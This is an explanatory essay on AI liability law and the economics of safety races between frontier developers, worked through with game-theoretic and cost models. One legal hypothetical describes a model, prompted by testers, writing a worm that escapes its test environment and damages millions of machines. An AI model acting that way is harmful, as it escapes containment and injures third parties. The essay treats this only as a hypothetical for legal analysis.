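# Equal Liability for All Domestic AI Developers as a Common Safety Floor

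## What is the argument that equal liability leaves the leader in place?

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. In the United States and other common-law countries, most of the rules on it belong to tort law, which lets an injured person sue someone for a civil wrong other than a broken contract. Familiar cases involve car accidents, medical malpractice and defective products, and harm from artificial intelligence is a new one. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others), compete with one another, and safety work takes time and money they could use to get ahead. One argument for liability is that if the law makes every developer in a country pay for the harm its systems cause, cutting safety becomes more expensive for all of them at once, so no developer loses its place by being careful.

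### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take due care, meaning the level of precaution a court requires. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives dynamite and a pet tiger as standard cases of strict liability. If the tiger bites a neighbour's hand, its owner must pay even if the fence was good. Common-law courts reserve this rule for activities they regard as abnormally dangerous.

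Courts ask narrow questions about care, which widens the gap between the rules. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects courts to treat AI the same way. They would ask whether a company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all.

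*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. Under negligence, the owners of those machines would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable precautions. Under strict liability, they would still have to trace the worm to the company, but its precautions would no longer be a defence.

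In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. He would build on it, partly because stricter rules might lead developers to hold back useful abilities. Strict liability for AI is so far mostly a proposal. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm that their models cause.

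### The safety dilemma between rivals

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, explains how competition could lead AI companies to neglect safety. Careful development takes testing, research into social effects and sometimes a delayed release, which are hardest to justify when being first matters most. A company that trades safety for speed can expect to finish higher in the race and push its rivals lower, so the rivals have a reason to cut safety too. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem because every company would be better off if all cooperated, yet each has an interest in defecting, given what it expects of the others.

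Recent accounts are similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, warns that a company that delays a release for further testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. It adds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on how well these work over time is still limited. Economists who model AI races treat the pattern as largely settled, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls competitive underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism.

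Ben Gil Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (2025) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. The payoffs here are invented, and each cell lists the developer's own payoff first.

| | Rival keeps up safety | Rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps up safety | 3, 3 (positions unchanged) | 0, 5 (rival gains ground) |
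| Developer cuts safety | 5, 0 (developer gains ground) | 1, 1 (positions unchanged, systems riskier) |

If the rival is careful, a developer's payoff is 5 if it cuts safety and 3 if it doesn't. If the rival cuts safety, the developer's payoff is 1 if it also cuts and 0 if it doesn't. Both therefore cut safety and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Their systems are more dangerous, and neither has gained on the other.

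All this assumes that being first is an advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this is uncertain, because a company that comes second can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies of other markets find that late entrants often do better. If being first is worth little, the 5 in the table shrinks, and so does the temptation to cut safety. Liability might still be worth having, since carelessly built systems would still injure outsiders, but there would be no race for it to correct.

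### The argument in steps

The argument below is a reconstruction from several works, because no single author seems to have put its parts together.

1. Safety work slows a developer down.
2. A developer that accepts the delay alone loses ground to rivals that do not, so each has a reason to cut safety.
3. A liability rule that covers every domestic developer makes each of them pay for the harm it causes. Cutting safety makes harm more likely, so it raises the sum that each can expect to pay.
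4. If that extra sum is larger than what the cut would gain, no developer profits from cutting, and all of them keep up their safety work.
5. Since all of them bear the same cost, none gains on another, and the ranking (who is first, second and so on) stays as it was.
6. The rule therefore works like a safety floor, a minimum level of safety that binds every competitor.

Steps 1 and 2 are the dilemma just described. The idea that liability makes a developer count the harm it does to others is central to Weil's case and to a long tradition in the economics of law. The claim about the ranking has much less support. Askell and colleagues observe that if every company cuts safety, each ends up in a position similar to the one it would have held if all had cooperated. But they are comparing two situations in which all companies behave alike, and they do not address whether a liability rule would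 make them behave alike.

Their support for the safety floor is also indirect. They ask why drug companies, which gain a good deal from reaching the market early, do not race each other to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market pressure have together made companies in older industries bear more of the cost of their failures, which raises the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers accept. Liability is one of four causes, and a drug also needs a regulator's approval before it can be sold, so the pharmaceutical case is poor evidence for what liability could do by itself. Van der Merwe and his co-authors, who worry that one company's bad practices could have a "contagion effect" on the others, would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one.

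Weil does not claim that liability would settle the race. His case rests on harm to third parties, who neither made the AI system nor bought it, and *Your AI Breaks It?* lists winner-take-all races among the limits of liability, as a possible source of other distortions. A post from LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, likewise says that race dynamics create distortions that third-party harm does not fully capture. Friedman also separates the race from the problem of collecting damages, and his remedy for the race is to make the other frontier developers cover what a bankrupt one cannot pay. Some supporters of liability may hope for more than a floor. According to Hyperdimensional's critical essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, they believe that liability is needed to create a "race to the top" on safety. The reconstructed argument is more modest, since its conclusion is only that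 careful developers will not fall behind.

A country's courts can most easily collect from companies with assets inside its borders, so a liability rule that binds every domestic developer may have little effect on rivals abroad.

### How large the charge has to be

Step 4 depends on liability costing developers more than the "alignment tax". People who work on AI safety use that term for the extra money and time it takes to build a system that does what its makers intend. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Weil called liability a "misalignment tax" and hoped it would be larger than the alignment tax. He did not estimate either.

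The table shows that the outcome depends on the size of the liability. Suppose liability lowers the payoff of any developer that cuts safety by 3 on average. Cutting while the rival is careful now yields 2, which is less than the 3 from joint caution. Cutting while the rival also cuts yields −2, which is less than the 0 from staying careful. The dilemma disappears because each developer does best to stay careful whatever the other does, and both end with 3 and keep their old positions.

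Suppose liability lowers the payoff from cutting safety by only 1.5. A developer whose rival is careful still gains by cutting, since 3.5 is more than 3. But a developer whose rival has already cut does better to stay careful, since cutting would leave it with −0.5 instead of 0. In the stable outcome, one developer cuts and gains ground while the other stays careful. With these payoffs, a weak but equal charge leaves the developers less level than no charge would, although it makes one of the two systems safer. Liability must exceed 2 to keep both careful, because 2 is what a developer gives up by staying careful while its rival does the same.

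The alignment tax is larger for a company in a race than for a company on its own. A month of extra testing costs either one a month of sales and salaries, but the company in a race may also lose its rank. A misalignment tax that covers the sales and salaries but not the lost rank is too small to change that company's decision.

### An equal rule and an equal burden

So far both developers have faced the same charge. An equal rule, one whose wording is the same for every domestic developer, does not guarantee that. What the argument requires is an equal burden: the rule must cost each developer the same for the same cut in safety. The difference between the two shows in the formula for expected liability, the sum that a developer can expect to pay on average:

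L = p × q × min(H, A)

Here p is the chance that the developer causes a harm, q is the chance that it then has to pay, H is the size of the harm in money and A is the value of the developer's assets. The formula uses min(H, A), the smaller of H and A, because nobody can collect more than the developer has. It is a simplification, since a real developer faces many possible harms of different sizes, but it is enough to separate the things that have to be equal. The rise in L that a safety cut would bring deters the developer from making it. If the cut raises p and changes nothing else, L rises by the increase in p, times q, times min(H, A).

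Suppose, again with invented figures, that a safety programme lowers the chance of a $10 billion harm from 5% to 1% and costs $150 million, including the cost of delay. If the harm occurs, the developer has a 50% chance of having to pay. For a developer with assets of $10 billion or more, dropping the programme raises expected liability from $50 million to $250 million. The $200 million increase is more than the $150 million saved, so it keeps the programme. For a smaller rival with $2 billion in assets, under the same law and with the same possible harm, expected liability rises only from $10 million to $50 million, so it does better to drop the programme. This is the top right cell of the table, where the richer developer alone is careful and its rival gains ground.

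Askell and colleagues noted in a 2019 footnote that a company may give too little weight to the worst outcomes if its ability to pay caps its expected cost from a catastrophe. Friedman uses the same cap to explain why developers lack a financial reason to keep adding precautions as the possible harm grows.

The choice between negligence and strict liability affects q, the chance of having to pay. Under negligence, q is zero, at least in principle, for any harm that happens despite due care. It may be low even for careless developers, because a victim must point to a precaution that would have prevented the injury. Strict liability removes that requirement, but other obstacles remain. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes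 harms as hard to trace to particular design choices, with responsibility spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. Weil adds that many victims may not sue if the harm is small compared with the cost of proving it.

These obstacles may differ between developers. A company that sells a chatbot under its own name is easier to identify than one whose model sits inside other firms' products. If q falls from one half to one fifth in the example above, the charge for dropping the programme falls from $200 million to $80 million, and even the rich developer does better by dropping the programme.

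The size of the harm can also differ, since the same failure does more damage in a system that more people rely on. H also depends on q at the top of the scale. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that judges who think liability for an enormous harm would be unfair sometimes find ways to limit it.

A developer's beliefs matter as much as the true figures, because it acts on its own estimate of L. When the AXRP interviewer objected that people disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, Weil granted that liability alone would do less to deter a company that doubts the danger. Two developers with identical systems and assets would then respond differently to the same law, and the more sceptical one would take the shortcut.

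The remaining term, p, brings the argument into conflict with a main purpose of liability. Weil contrasts AI with carbon dioxide. A tonne of the gas does the same damage whoever emits it, so a flat tax per tonne makes sense, but two AI systems of the same size can carry very different risks. Liability appeals to him because a company that takes more precautions pays less. Precautions are partly a matter of choice, and a developer can avoid the higher charge by taking them. But some systems may be more dangerous to begin with, so that the same shortcut adds more risk at one company than at another. The company with the more dangerous system then has to pay more for the shortcut or give up more speed to avoid paying. If that company is the leader, a liability rule that works as Weil intends will narrow its lead.

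## Does an equal cost keep competitors in the same order?

Step 5 of the argument is that when all developers bear the same cost, their ranking stays the same and none of them gains on another. These are separate claims, because a developer can lose most of its lead over its rivals and still be first. Assuming the burden really is equal, one can use simple economic models of competition to calculate how it would affect the ranking and the lead.

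### A contest for one prize

Two developers compete for one prize, such as the profits from being first with a much more capable system. Each can go faster by hiring researchers, renting computing power or leaving out safety tests. Economists often model such a race as a lottery in which each unit of speed is a ticket, and a developer's chance of winning is its share of all the tickets. The faster developer is more likely to win but can still lose. Corchón's survey of the field, *The theory of contests*, notes that other economists have derived formulas of this kind from models of innovation tournaments and patent races.

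Write V for the value of the prize, x1 and x2 for the speeds that the developers choose, and c1 and c2 for what a unit of speed costs each of them. Developer 1 then expects a profit of

x1 / (x1 + x2) × V − c1 × x1

It buys more speed until another unit would cost as much as it adds to the expected prize, which happens when V × x2 / (x1 + x2)² equals c1. For developer 2, the same reasoning gives V × x1 / (x1 + x2)² = c2. Dividing one equation by the other leaves x2 / x1 = c1 / c2. The two developers therefore spend the same amount in total, and the one with cheaper speed gets more for its money. Developer 1's chance of winning is

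c2 / (c1 + c2)

If speed costs the leader 1 per unit and the follower 2, the leader has a 2/3 chance of winning. A bigger prize makes both developers race faster but doesn't change their odds.

Leaving out tests is one way to go faster, so under a liability rule a faster developer can expect to pay more in damages. Suppose this adds 1 to the cost of each unit of speed for both developers. The costs rise from 1 and 2 to 2 and 3, and the leader's chance falls to 60%. The follower gains because the odds depend on the ratio of the costs, and the same charge doubles the leader's cost while raising the follower's by only half. A proportional tax on research spending would multiply both costs by the same factor and leave the odds unchanged, but an equal burden here means adding the same sum of money to both costs for the same cut in safety.

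In this contest, then, step 5 is right about the ranking but wrong about the lead. An equal charge of any size leaves the leader's cost below the follower's, so the leader's chance of winning stays above one half, though it moves closer to one half as the charge grows. As long as both developers want the prize equally, only a charge that falls more heavily on the leader can put the follower ahead.

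The charge also slows the race. With a prize of 90, the leader cuts its speed from 20 units to 10.8 and the follower from 10 to 7.2, so their combined speed falls from 30 to 18. The follower's odds improve because the leader slows by 46% and the follower by only 28%.

The lottery gives speed a particular amount of influence over the result, and the true amount could be smaller. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, use a more general formula with an exponent r, which measures how strongly relative effort affects the chance of winning:

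c2^r / (c1^r + c2^r)

The ordinary lottery is the case r = 1. With r = 1/2, luck matters more, and the leader's chance of winning is 59% before the charge and 55% after it. Fan and colleagues mainly study rivals that compete on several fronts at once, such as two firms working on several technologies, where the prize depends on how many fronts each wins. Suppose the prize goes to whoever wins at least two of three fronts, again with r = 1/2. The leader's advantages on the three fronts add up, so its overall chance is 63% before the charge and 58% after it. The charge again shrinks the lead without changing the ranking.

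With three developers, an equal charge can slow the race and also bring in a competitor that would otherwise stay out. Corchón gives a formula for any number of competitors and a condition for which of them race at all. If three developers have costs of 1, 1 and 2.5 per unit of speed, the third stays out, because entering is worthwhile only at a cost below 2 while the other two race at full speed. Each of the leaders then has a 50% chance of winning. If an equal charge adds 1 to everyone's cost, the leaders slow down enough that entering is worthwhile at any cost below 4. The third developer's cost is now 3.5, so it enters with a chance of about 7%, and the leaders' chances fall to about 47% each.

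All these results assume that the developers value the prize equally. In Corchón's general formula, the chances of winning depend on each competitor's cost divided by the value it puts on winning. Suppose speed costs developer 1 only 1 per unit and winning is worth 10 to it, while developer 2 pays 4 per unit but would gain 20, perhaps because it owns a cloud business whose capacity the new system would fill. The ratios are 0.1 and 0.2, so developer 1 has a 67% chance of winning. A charge of 5 on both raises the ratios to 0.6 and 0.45, and developer 1's chance falls to 43%. In this example, any equal charge above 2 reverses the order. As the charge grows, the original difference in costs matters less, and the order depends more on how much each developer values winning. Frontier developers range from startups to divisions of the largest technology companies, so winning is unlikely to be worth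 the same to all of them.

### A market with paying customers

Developers also sell things, and a market works differently from a race. In the standard model named after the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, each firm decides how much to sell and the price falls as total sales rise. Let the price be 10 minus total sales. A firm with cost c1 per unit that sells q1 while its rival sells q2 makes a profit of

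(10 − q1 − q2 − c1) × q1

It does best when 10 − 2q1 − q2 = c1. The rival's condition is the same with the subscripts exchanged, and solving the pair gives

q1 = (10 − 2c1 + c2) / 3

With unit costs of 1 and 2, the leader sells 3.33 units and the follower 2.33, so the leader has 59% of the market. Adding 3 to both costs cuts each firm's sales by one unit. That is a larger fraction of the follower's sales than of the leader's, so the leader's share rises to 64%. With 7 added, the leader sells one unit at a price of 9, and the follower sells nothing because its unit cost is also 9.

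The table sets the two models side by side, starting from costs of 1 and 2 in both.

| Change to both costs | Leader's chance in the contest | Leader's share of the market |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 59% |
| Add 1 | 60% | 60% |
| Add 3 | 56% | 64% |
| Add 7 | 53% | 100% |
| Double | 67% | 71% |

The leader stays ahead in every row, but as the charge grows, the contest becomes more even and the market moves closer to a monopoly.

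Cowan (2023), in *Welfare-Increasing Monopolization*, explains when an equal cost favours the more efficient firm. He studies retailers that buy from the same supplier, so a rise in the wholesale price adds the same amount to the cost of every one of them. If there are n retailers and one of them has a market share of s, its part of the total cut in sales is

1/n + E × (s − 1/n)

E measures how sharply the demand curve bends. When demand is a straight line, E is zero and every firm cuts its sales by the same amount, as in the example. The formula implies that the leader's market share rises when E is below 1 and falls when E is above 1. When E is 1, each firm cuts its sales in proportion to its size, so market shares do not change.

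The contest is equivalent to a market with a high E. Suppose customers spend a fixed total of V on AI services whatever the price. A firm that sells x1 units out of x1 + x2 then takes in x1 / (x1 + x2) × V, which is its expected prize in the lottery. E equals 2 for these customers, just outside the range Cowan allows, but his formula still works for two firms. It gives the same result as the contest: when total sales fall slightly, the leader accounts for five sixths of the fall, although it has only two thirds of the market. The two models disagree about the lead because the prize in the contest is fixed, while the market in the other model shrinks as costs rise.

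An equal charge does not change which firm sells more. Subtracting one firm's profit-maximizing condition from the other's cancels any charge common to both. With straight-line demand, the leader therefore outsells the follower by c2 − c1, the difference in their unit costs. With curved demand, the gap can change in size, but the leader still sells more. This assumes that the firms sell identical products, which is a stretch for AI systems of differing quality.

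Large charges can affect the lead more strongly. Cowan describes a market with E = −5 and five retailers, in which any firm with more than 24% of sales responds to a higher common cost by selling more, because its weaker rivals cut their sales so much. In another of his examples, one efficient retailer has 40% of the market and four less efficient ones share the rest. When a monopoly supplier raises the wholesale price from zero to 0.46, compared with an original retail price of 1.20, all four weaker retailers leave.

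Whether the charge widens the lead also depends on how one measures the lead. In the straight-line example, a charge of 3 reduces the leader's profit from 11.1 to 5.4 and the follower's from 5.4 to 1.8. The leader goes from earning twice as much as the follower to earning three times as much, but the gap between their profits narrows from 5.7 to 3.7. If developers pay for the next generation of systems out of profits, that gap may matter more than market share.

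Frontier developers sell their current systems while racing to build the next ones, so they compete in both a market and a contest. An equal charge should narrow the lead if they compete mostly for a fixed prize for being first, but it will probably widen the lead if they compete mostly for ordinary sales. The charge is a greater threat to a follower's survival in the market, where the follower can lose all its customers, than in the contest.

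### A race in which safety costs speed

In the contest and the market, safety enters only as one of the things that lower the cost of speed or sales. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats safety as a separate choice. Each team in the model has a capability c. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which extends the model, describes c as how quickly the team could build the system with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions. Each team also chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the system first. The system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

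Suppose one team has a capability of 1.0 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, while a less capable team has a capability of 0.8 and chooses a safety level of 0.2. Their scores are 0.4 and 0.6, so the less capable team wins, and its system has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. If the law requires a safety level of at least 0.6, the less capable team's score drops to 0.2 while the other team's stays at 0.4, so the order reverses.

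A safety floor therefore preserves the ranking by capability, meaning the order developers would have if they were all equally careful. That order may differ from the one on the day the rule takes effect, because the floor does not protect a position won by cutting safety, nor should it. Step 5 needs rewording to allow for this. A developer that is first because it tests less than its rivals has good reason to oppose the rule.

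Whether anyone can get ahead in this way depends on how the teams respond to each other. Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for its Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The choices of 0.6 and 0.2 are not an equilibrium. Suppose each team values its own working system at 1 and a rival's success at 0, the same as a disaster. The more capable team in the example then gets nothing. If it reduced its safety from 0.6 to just under 0.4, its score would rise above 0.6 and it would win, with a nearly 40% chance that its system works. The less capable team could then regain first place by going just below 0.2, and the teams would keep undercutting each other until the more capable team's safety had fallen to 0.2 and its score had reached 0.8. Its rival could match that score only by taking no precautions, which makes disaster certain.

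The general result depends on the teams' enmity, e, which is 1 if a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster and 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins. Let Δ be the difference in capability between the top two teams. If the top team chooses safety s, the other team can win only by choosing safety below s − Δ, which gives it a working system with a probability of at most s − Δ. Letting the top team win is worth (1 − e) × s to it. It therefore prefers to lose as long as s is no higher than Δ / e, and the top team can choose that much safety without being undercut. With Δ = 0.2 and e = 1, the winner's safety is 0.2, as in the example. If e were 0.5, it would be 0.4.

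The more capable team always wins. It can match its rival's score while keeping Δ more safety, and however low its enmity, it prefers winning that way to letting a less careful rival win. Armstrong and colleagues find the same ranking when teams know less. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all choose the same safety level and the most capable team wins. If each team knows only its own capability, less capable teams take more risks, but not enough to overtake more capable ones. For example, with two teams, e = 1 and capabilities of 1.0 and 0.8, the teams choose safety levels of 0.5 and 0.4 and score 0.5 and 0.4.

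In the basic model, nobody gets ahead of a more capable rival by cutting safety, because the rival cuts too. The harm from competition is that the winner's system is dangerous. Carelessness can win a developer the lead only in cases the model leaves out. For example, a rival might keep a promise about safety even when that means losing, or might discover too late that the developer had stopped testing. Armstrong and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty about capabilities and safety levels, and different levels of enmity between teams. Their result for teams that know only their own capability assumes that every team follows the same rule, so it would not cover such cases. Real developers rarely know exactly how careful their competitors are, which makes the 0.6 and 0.2 example more realistic than the equilibrium suggests.

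Where rivals do respond to each other, a floor helps the more capable team to be safer than the law requires. With a minimum safety level of 0.6, the less capable team can score no higher than 0.2. The more capable team can therefore raise its safety to just under 0.8 and still win, so the ranking doesn't change. Its chance of causing a disaster falls from 80% to about 20%.

### Losses that fall on everyone

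Some catastrophes would hurt every developer, including the one that caused them. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a race already under way, this shared harm does not by itself deter any developer, however large it is.

Two developers can each deploy an AI system of enormous value V, and going first costs I. With probability π the system is safe. The first to deploy then keeps most of V, while the other gets a share S, which may be close to zero. With probability 1 − π the system causes a catastrophe that costs each developer D. The first to deploy can expect

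(1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

and the developer that waits can expect

S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

A developer goes first if that is worth more than waiting. The catastrophe term is the same on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels, and the developer deploys as soon as V passes the threshold

V* = I / ((1 − 2S) × π)

The threshold doesn't depend on D, the cost of a catastrophe to each developer. If I is 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe and the other developer gets no share, the threshold is 12.5. Suppose V is 20 and D is 100. Going first is worth 16 − 20 − 10 = −14 and waiting is worth −20, so the developer deploys even though it expects to lose by it. If D were 1,000, the figures would be −194 and −200, and the developer would still deploy. Tan calls the range of V in which developers deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". Here it runs from 12.5 to 37.5. It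 widens as D grows, because the threshold stays the same while the V needed to break even rises.

D cancels out only if, when one developer waits, the other deploys a system that is equally likely to fail. If waiting keeps everyone safe, D affects the choice again. Tan gives the example of a nuclear standoff, in which neither side is hurt as long as neither strikes, so greater destruction makes a first strike less attractive. He also discusses a 2025 RAND Corporation study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who find that two rivals can settle on mutual restraint if the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan attributes the difference to their modeling the choice before the race begins. Whether a shared danger restrains developers therefore depends partly on whether each believes the others would stop too.

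A charge that only the deploying developer pays does not cancel. Call it P, and suppose the developer owes it if its system fails. The threshold becomes

V* = (I + (1 − π) × P) / ((1 − 2S) × π)

With the same figures and a charge of 50, the threshold is (10 + 0.2 × 50) / 0.8 = 25, twice what it was. For the system worth 20, going first is now worth −24 while waiting is still worth −20, so the developer waits. Suppose instead that the law made both developers pay 50 after a catastrophe, whoever had caused it. Going first would be worth −24 and waiting −30, so the developer would deploy, as it did with no charge. The developer that deploys pays the same amount in both versions, but the charge makes it wait only if waiting avoids the charge.

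Tan's charge is a deposit that a developer must make before deployment and forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm follows. His formula doesn't quite match this, because it multiplies the charge by the chance of failure. A deposit that the developer was certain to lose would raise the threshold in the example to 75. The formula is closer to ordinary liability, which the developer pays only after harm occurs.

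Tan also calculates that the charge should be twice D. A planner who cared about both developers would count the catastrophe twice, and it takes a charge of that size to make a developer choose as the planner would. If D is 100, the charge is 200 and the threshold rises to 62.5. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, so he regards the rule as a target for severe but survivable disasters and argues that smaller charges would still help. His planner counts only the two developers' losses, but the case for liability rests on harm to outsiders, and including that harm would make the right charge even larger.

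The developers in this game are identical, so the model has no ranking for a charge to preserve. A ranking can arise if they disagree about safety. If a developer thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%, going first appears to reduce the danger. With D at 100, its threshold drops from 12.5 to 6.25. The size of the catastrophe matters again here, but in the wrong direction, because a developer that fears a larger catastrophe deploys sooner to keep its rival from going first. A charge of 50 raises this developer's threshold to 18.75, the same increase of 12.5 as before. The charge therefore delays the confident developer but doesn't remove its reason to go ahead of others.

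### What a charge must depend on

Bova and colleagues found a similar cancellation when they added a windfall clause to the race between teams of different capability. Under this clause, developers promise to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. The promise reduces the value of the outcome for winners and losers by a common factor, which has no effect on how much safety they choose. The clause helps because it also narrows the gap between winning and losing. For example, if the winner donates half of its profits and the teams regard the donation as 80% as good as keeping the money, the common factor is 0.9. With e = 1 and a capability difference of 0.2, the narrower gap raises the winner's safety from 0.2 to 0.36.

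The same point applies to fixed costs. In the contest with a prize of 90, the leader can expect a profit of 40 and the follower 10. A fee of 5 that both had to pay whatever they did would not change their speeds or odds. A fee of 15 for taking part would not change their choice of speed either, but the follower would expect a loss if it stayed in the race. Because taking part is also a form of conduct, a fee for it can drive out the weaker developer.

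A charge changes developers' behavior only to the extent that it depends on that behavior. Suppose that in the race between teams with capabilities of 1.0 and 0.8, again with e = 1, the law collects half the value of the prize after a disaster. If every team has to pay, whoever caused the disaster, the winner's safety rises only from 0.2 to 0.3. It rises at all because a team that overtakes its rival by being less careful makes the disaster, and so its own payment, more likely. If only the team that caused the disaster pays, winning with a safety level below one third is worse than losing the race. The less capable team won't go lower than that, so its score is at most 0.47, and the more capable team can win with a safety level of 0.53. In both versions the more capable team comes first.

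## Does liability work like a minimum safety standard?

Step 6 of the argument treats liability as a safety floor, which would set a minimum level of care. Liability instead makes developers pay for harm, and each developer decides how much care is worth taking to avoid paying. Developers facing the same liability can therefore choose different levels of care, and how much those levels differ depends on whether the rule is strict liability or negligence.

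### One price, two levels of care

Suppose two developers are each about to release a system. Let x be the amount of care a developer takes, such as testing and safeguards, and let k be its cost per unit of care, including the cost of delay. The expected harm from the release (the chance of an accident times the damage it would do) is 100 / (1 + x). It is 100 with no care and 50 after one unit, and each further unit prevents less than the one before. The figures are invented, with harm and costs in millions of dollars. The first developer has k = 1, and the second has k = 4, perhaps because it has fewer safety researchers and must build its tests from scratch.

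Under strict liability a developer pays for its care and for the harm, so it wants to make this sum as small as possible:

kx + 100 / (1 + x)

Each developer keeps adding care until another unit would cost as much as the harm it prevents. That happens when k = 100 / (1 + x)², which gives x = 10/√k − 1. The first developer takes 9 units of care and the second takes 4.

Now suppose the rule is negligence and courts set due care at 6 units. A developer that takes 6 units pays only for that care, while one that takes fewer also pays for the harm. The first developer pays 6 if it complies and at least 20 if it doesn't. The second pays 24 if it complies and at least 36 if it doesn't. Both take exactly 6 units, since a seventh would add to their costs without reducing their liability.

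| Rule | Developer | Care | Expected harm | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | k = 1 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Strict liability | k = 4 | 4 | 20 | 36 |
| Negligence, due care 6 | k = 1 | 6 | 14.3 | 6 |
| Negligence, due care 6 | k = 4 | 6 | 14.3 | 24 |

Negligence works more like a floor, because both developers end up at the same level of care. It also stops the first developer from going higher. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) proves in general that nobody takes more than due care, because due care is enough to escape liability.

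Neither rule produces the equal burden that step 5 requires. The second developer's burden is 17 higher than the first's under strict liability and 18 higher under negligence. If most of k is delay, the second developer takes about four times as long as the first to reach the common level of 6.

An economist may see the unequal levels of care under strict liability as a merit. Care and harm for the two developers add up to 55 under strict liability, compared with 58.6 when due care is set at 6 and 58.2 at the best common level, about 5.3. The total is lower under strict liability because the developer for whom care costs less takes more of it. Strict liability is also simpler for courts. As Shavell points out, they need only measure the harm, whereas under negligence they must also work out the right level of care and how much the developer took.

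Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, prefers liability to government safety rules for similar reasons. Agencies know less about frontier systems than the companies do, so he expects some rules to be too strict and others too lax. He thinks rules are good at spreading established practices but poor at making companies look for new ones. These are good arguments for putting a price on harm, but step 6 needs a minimum level of safety that holds for every developer.

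Negligence sets a minimum safety standard only if courts require the same level of care from every developer. In Shavell's model, courts set due care at the level that minimizes the total cost of care and harm, which would be 9 for the first developer and 4 for the second. If courts tailored due care to each company in this way, developers would take the same unequal levels of care as under strict liability. Under California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. It is unclear whether a shortage of safety staff counts as part of a developer's situation.

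Courts also cannot raise the level of care without limit. The second developer's cheapest alternative to complying is to take 4 units of care and pay for the harm, which costs 36 in total, so it complies with any due care up to 9. If courts set due care at 10, complying would cost 40 and it would choose the alternative, while the first developer would take all 10 units. A regulator that can refuse a licence can prevent a company from making that choice.

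### How courts settle on due care

In practice, courts have no number like 6 to work with. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, they consult earlier cases, expert opinion, industry customs and standards, and statutes. Ignoring industry safety standards counts strongly against a defendant. If the defendant broke a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm it caused, courts often treat this as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Obeying regulations helps a defendant less, because courts usually consider it necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability. A legislature could change that by promising immunity to companies that meet a given standard. Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary of such immunity, since companies would have less reason to go beyond the standard and safety practices might stop improving.

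Industry practice is an awkward standard for restraining the industry, because if every developer shortens its tests to keep up with the others, the practice that courts use for comparison gets worse too. A victim can still argue that the whole industry was careless, but that is harder than showing that one company did less than the rest. If practice falls from 6 units of care to 3 and courts follow it, both developers take 3, and the expected harm from each rises from 14.3 to 25.

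Practice can also improve. If the first developer took 8 units and courts began to expect 8 from everyone, the first developer's costs would rise by 2 and the second's by 8. A company that is good at safety might therefore gain by setting a demanding example, if courts notice.

Statutes probably provide a firmer standard. Ramakrishnan notes that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to disclose their protocols against dangerous misuse. These laws make it easier to find a developer at fault for having no protocol, but they probably help less in deciding how much testing is enough.

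Van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on companies that make general-purpose AI models, and each of the 50 states has its own tort law, so developers have to guess what a court will demand. Suppose half of the courts would set due care at 2 and the other half at 10, so that the average is still 6. The first developer takes 10 units of care at a cost of 10 and avoids liability everywhere. The same protection would cost the second developer 40, so it does better to take about 2.5 units, which satisfies the lenient courts, and risk damages in the others, at a total expected cost of 24.3. The gap between the two developers' levels of care is therefore wider under the vague standard than under strict liability.

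Courts also update the law slowly, because a tort case can take years or even decades to reach a judgment and most viable claims settle before then. Suppose a new generation of systems makes the expected harm four times as large. Strict liability immediately gives the first developer reason to raise its care from 9 units to 19, and the second from 4 to 9. Under negligence, both stay at 6 until courts demand more, and the expected harm from each is 57, compared with 20 and 40 under strict liability.

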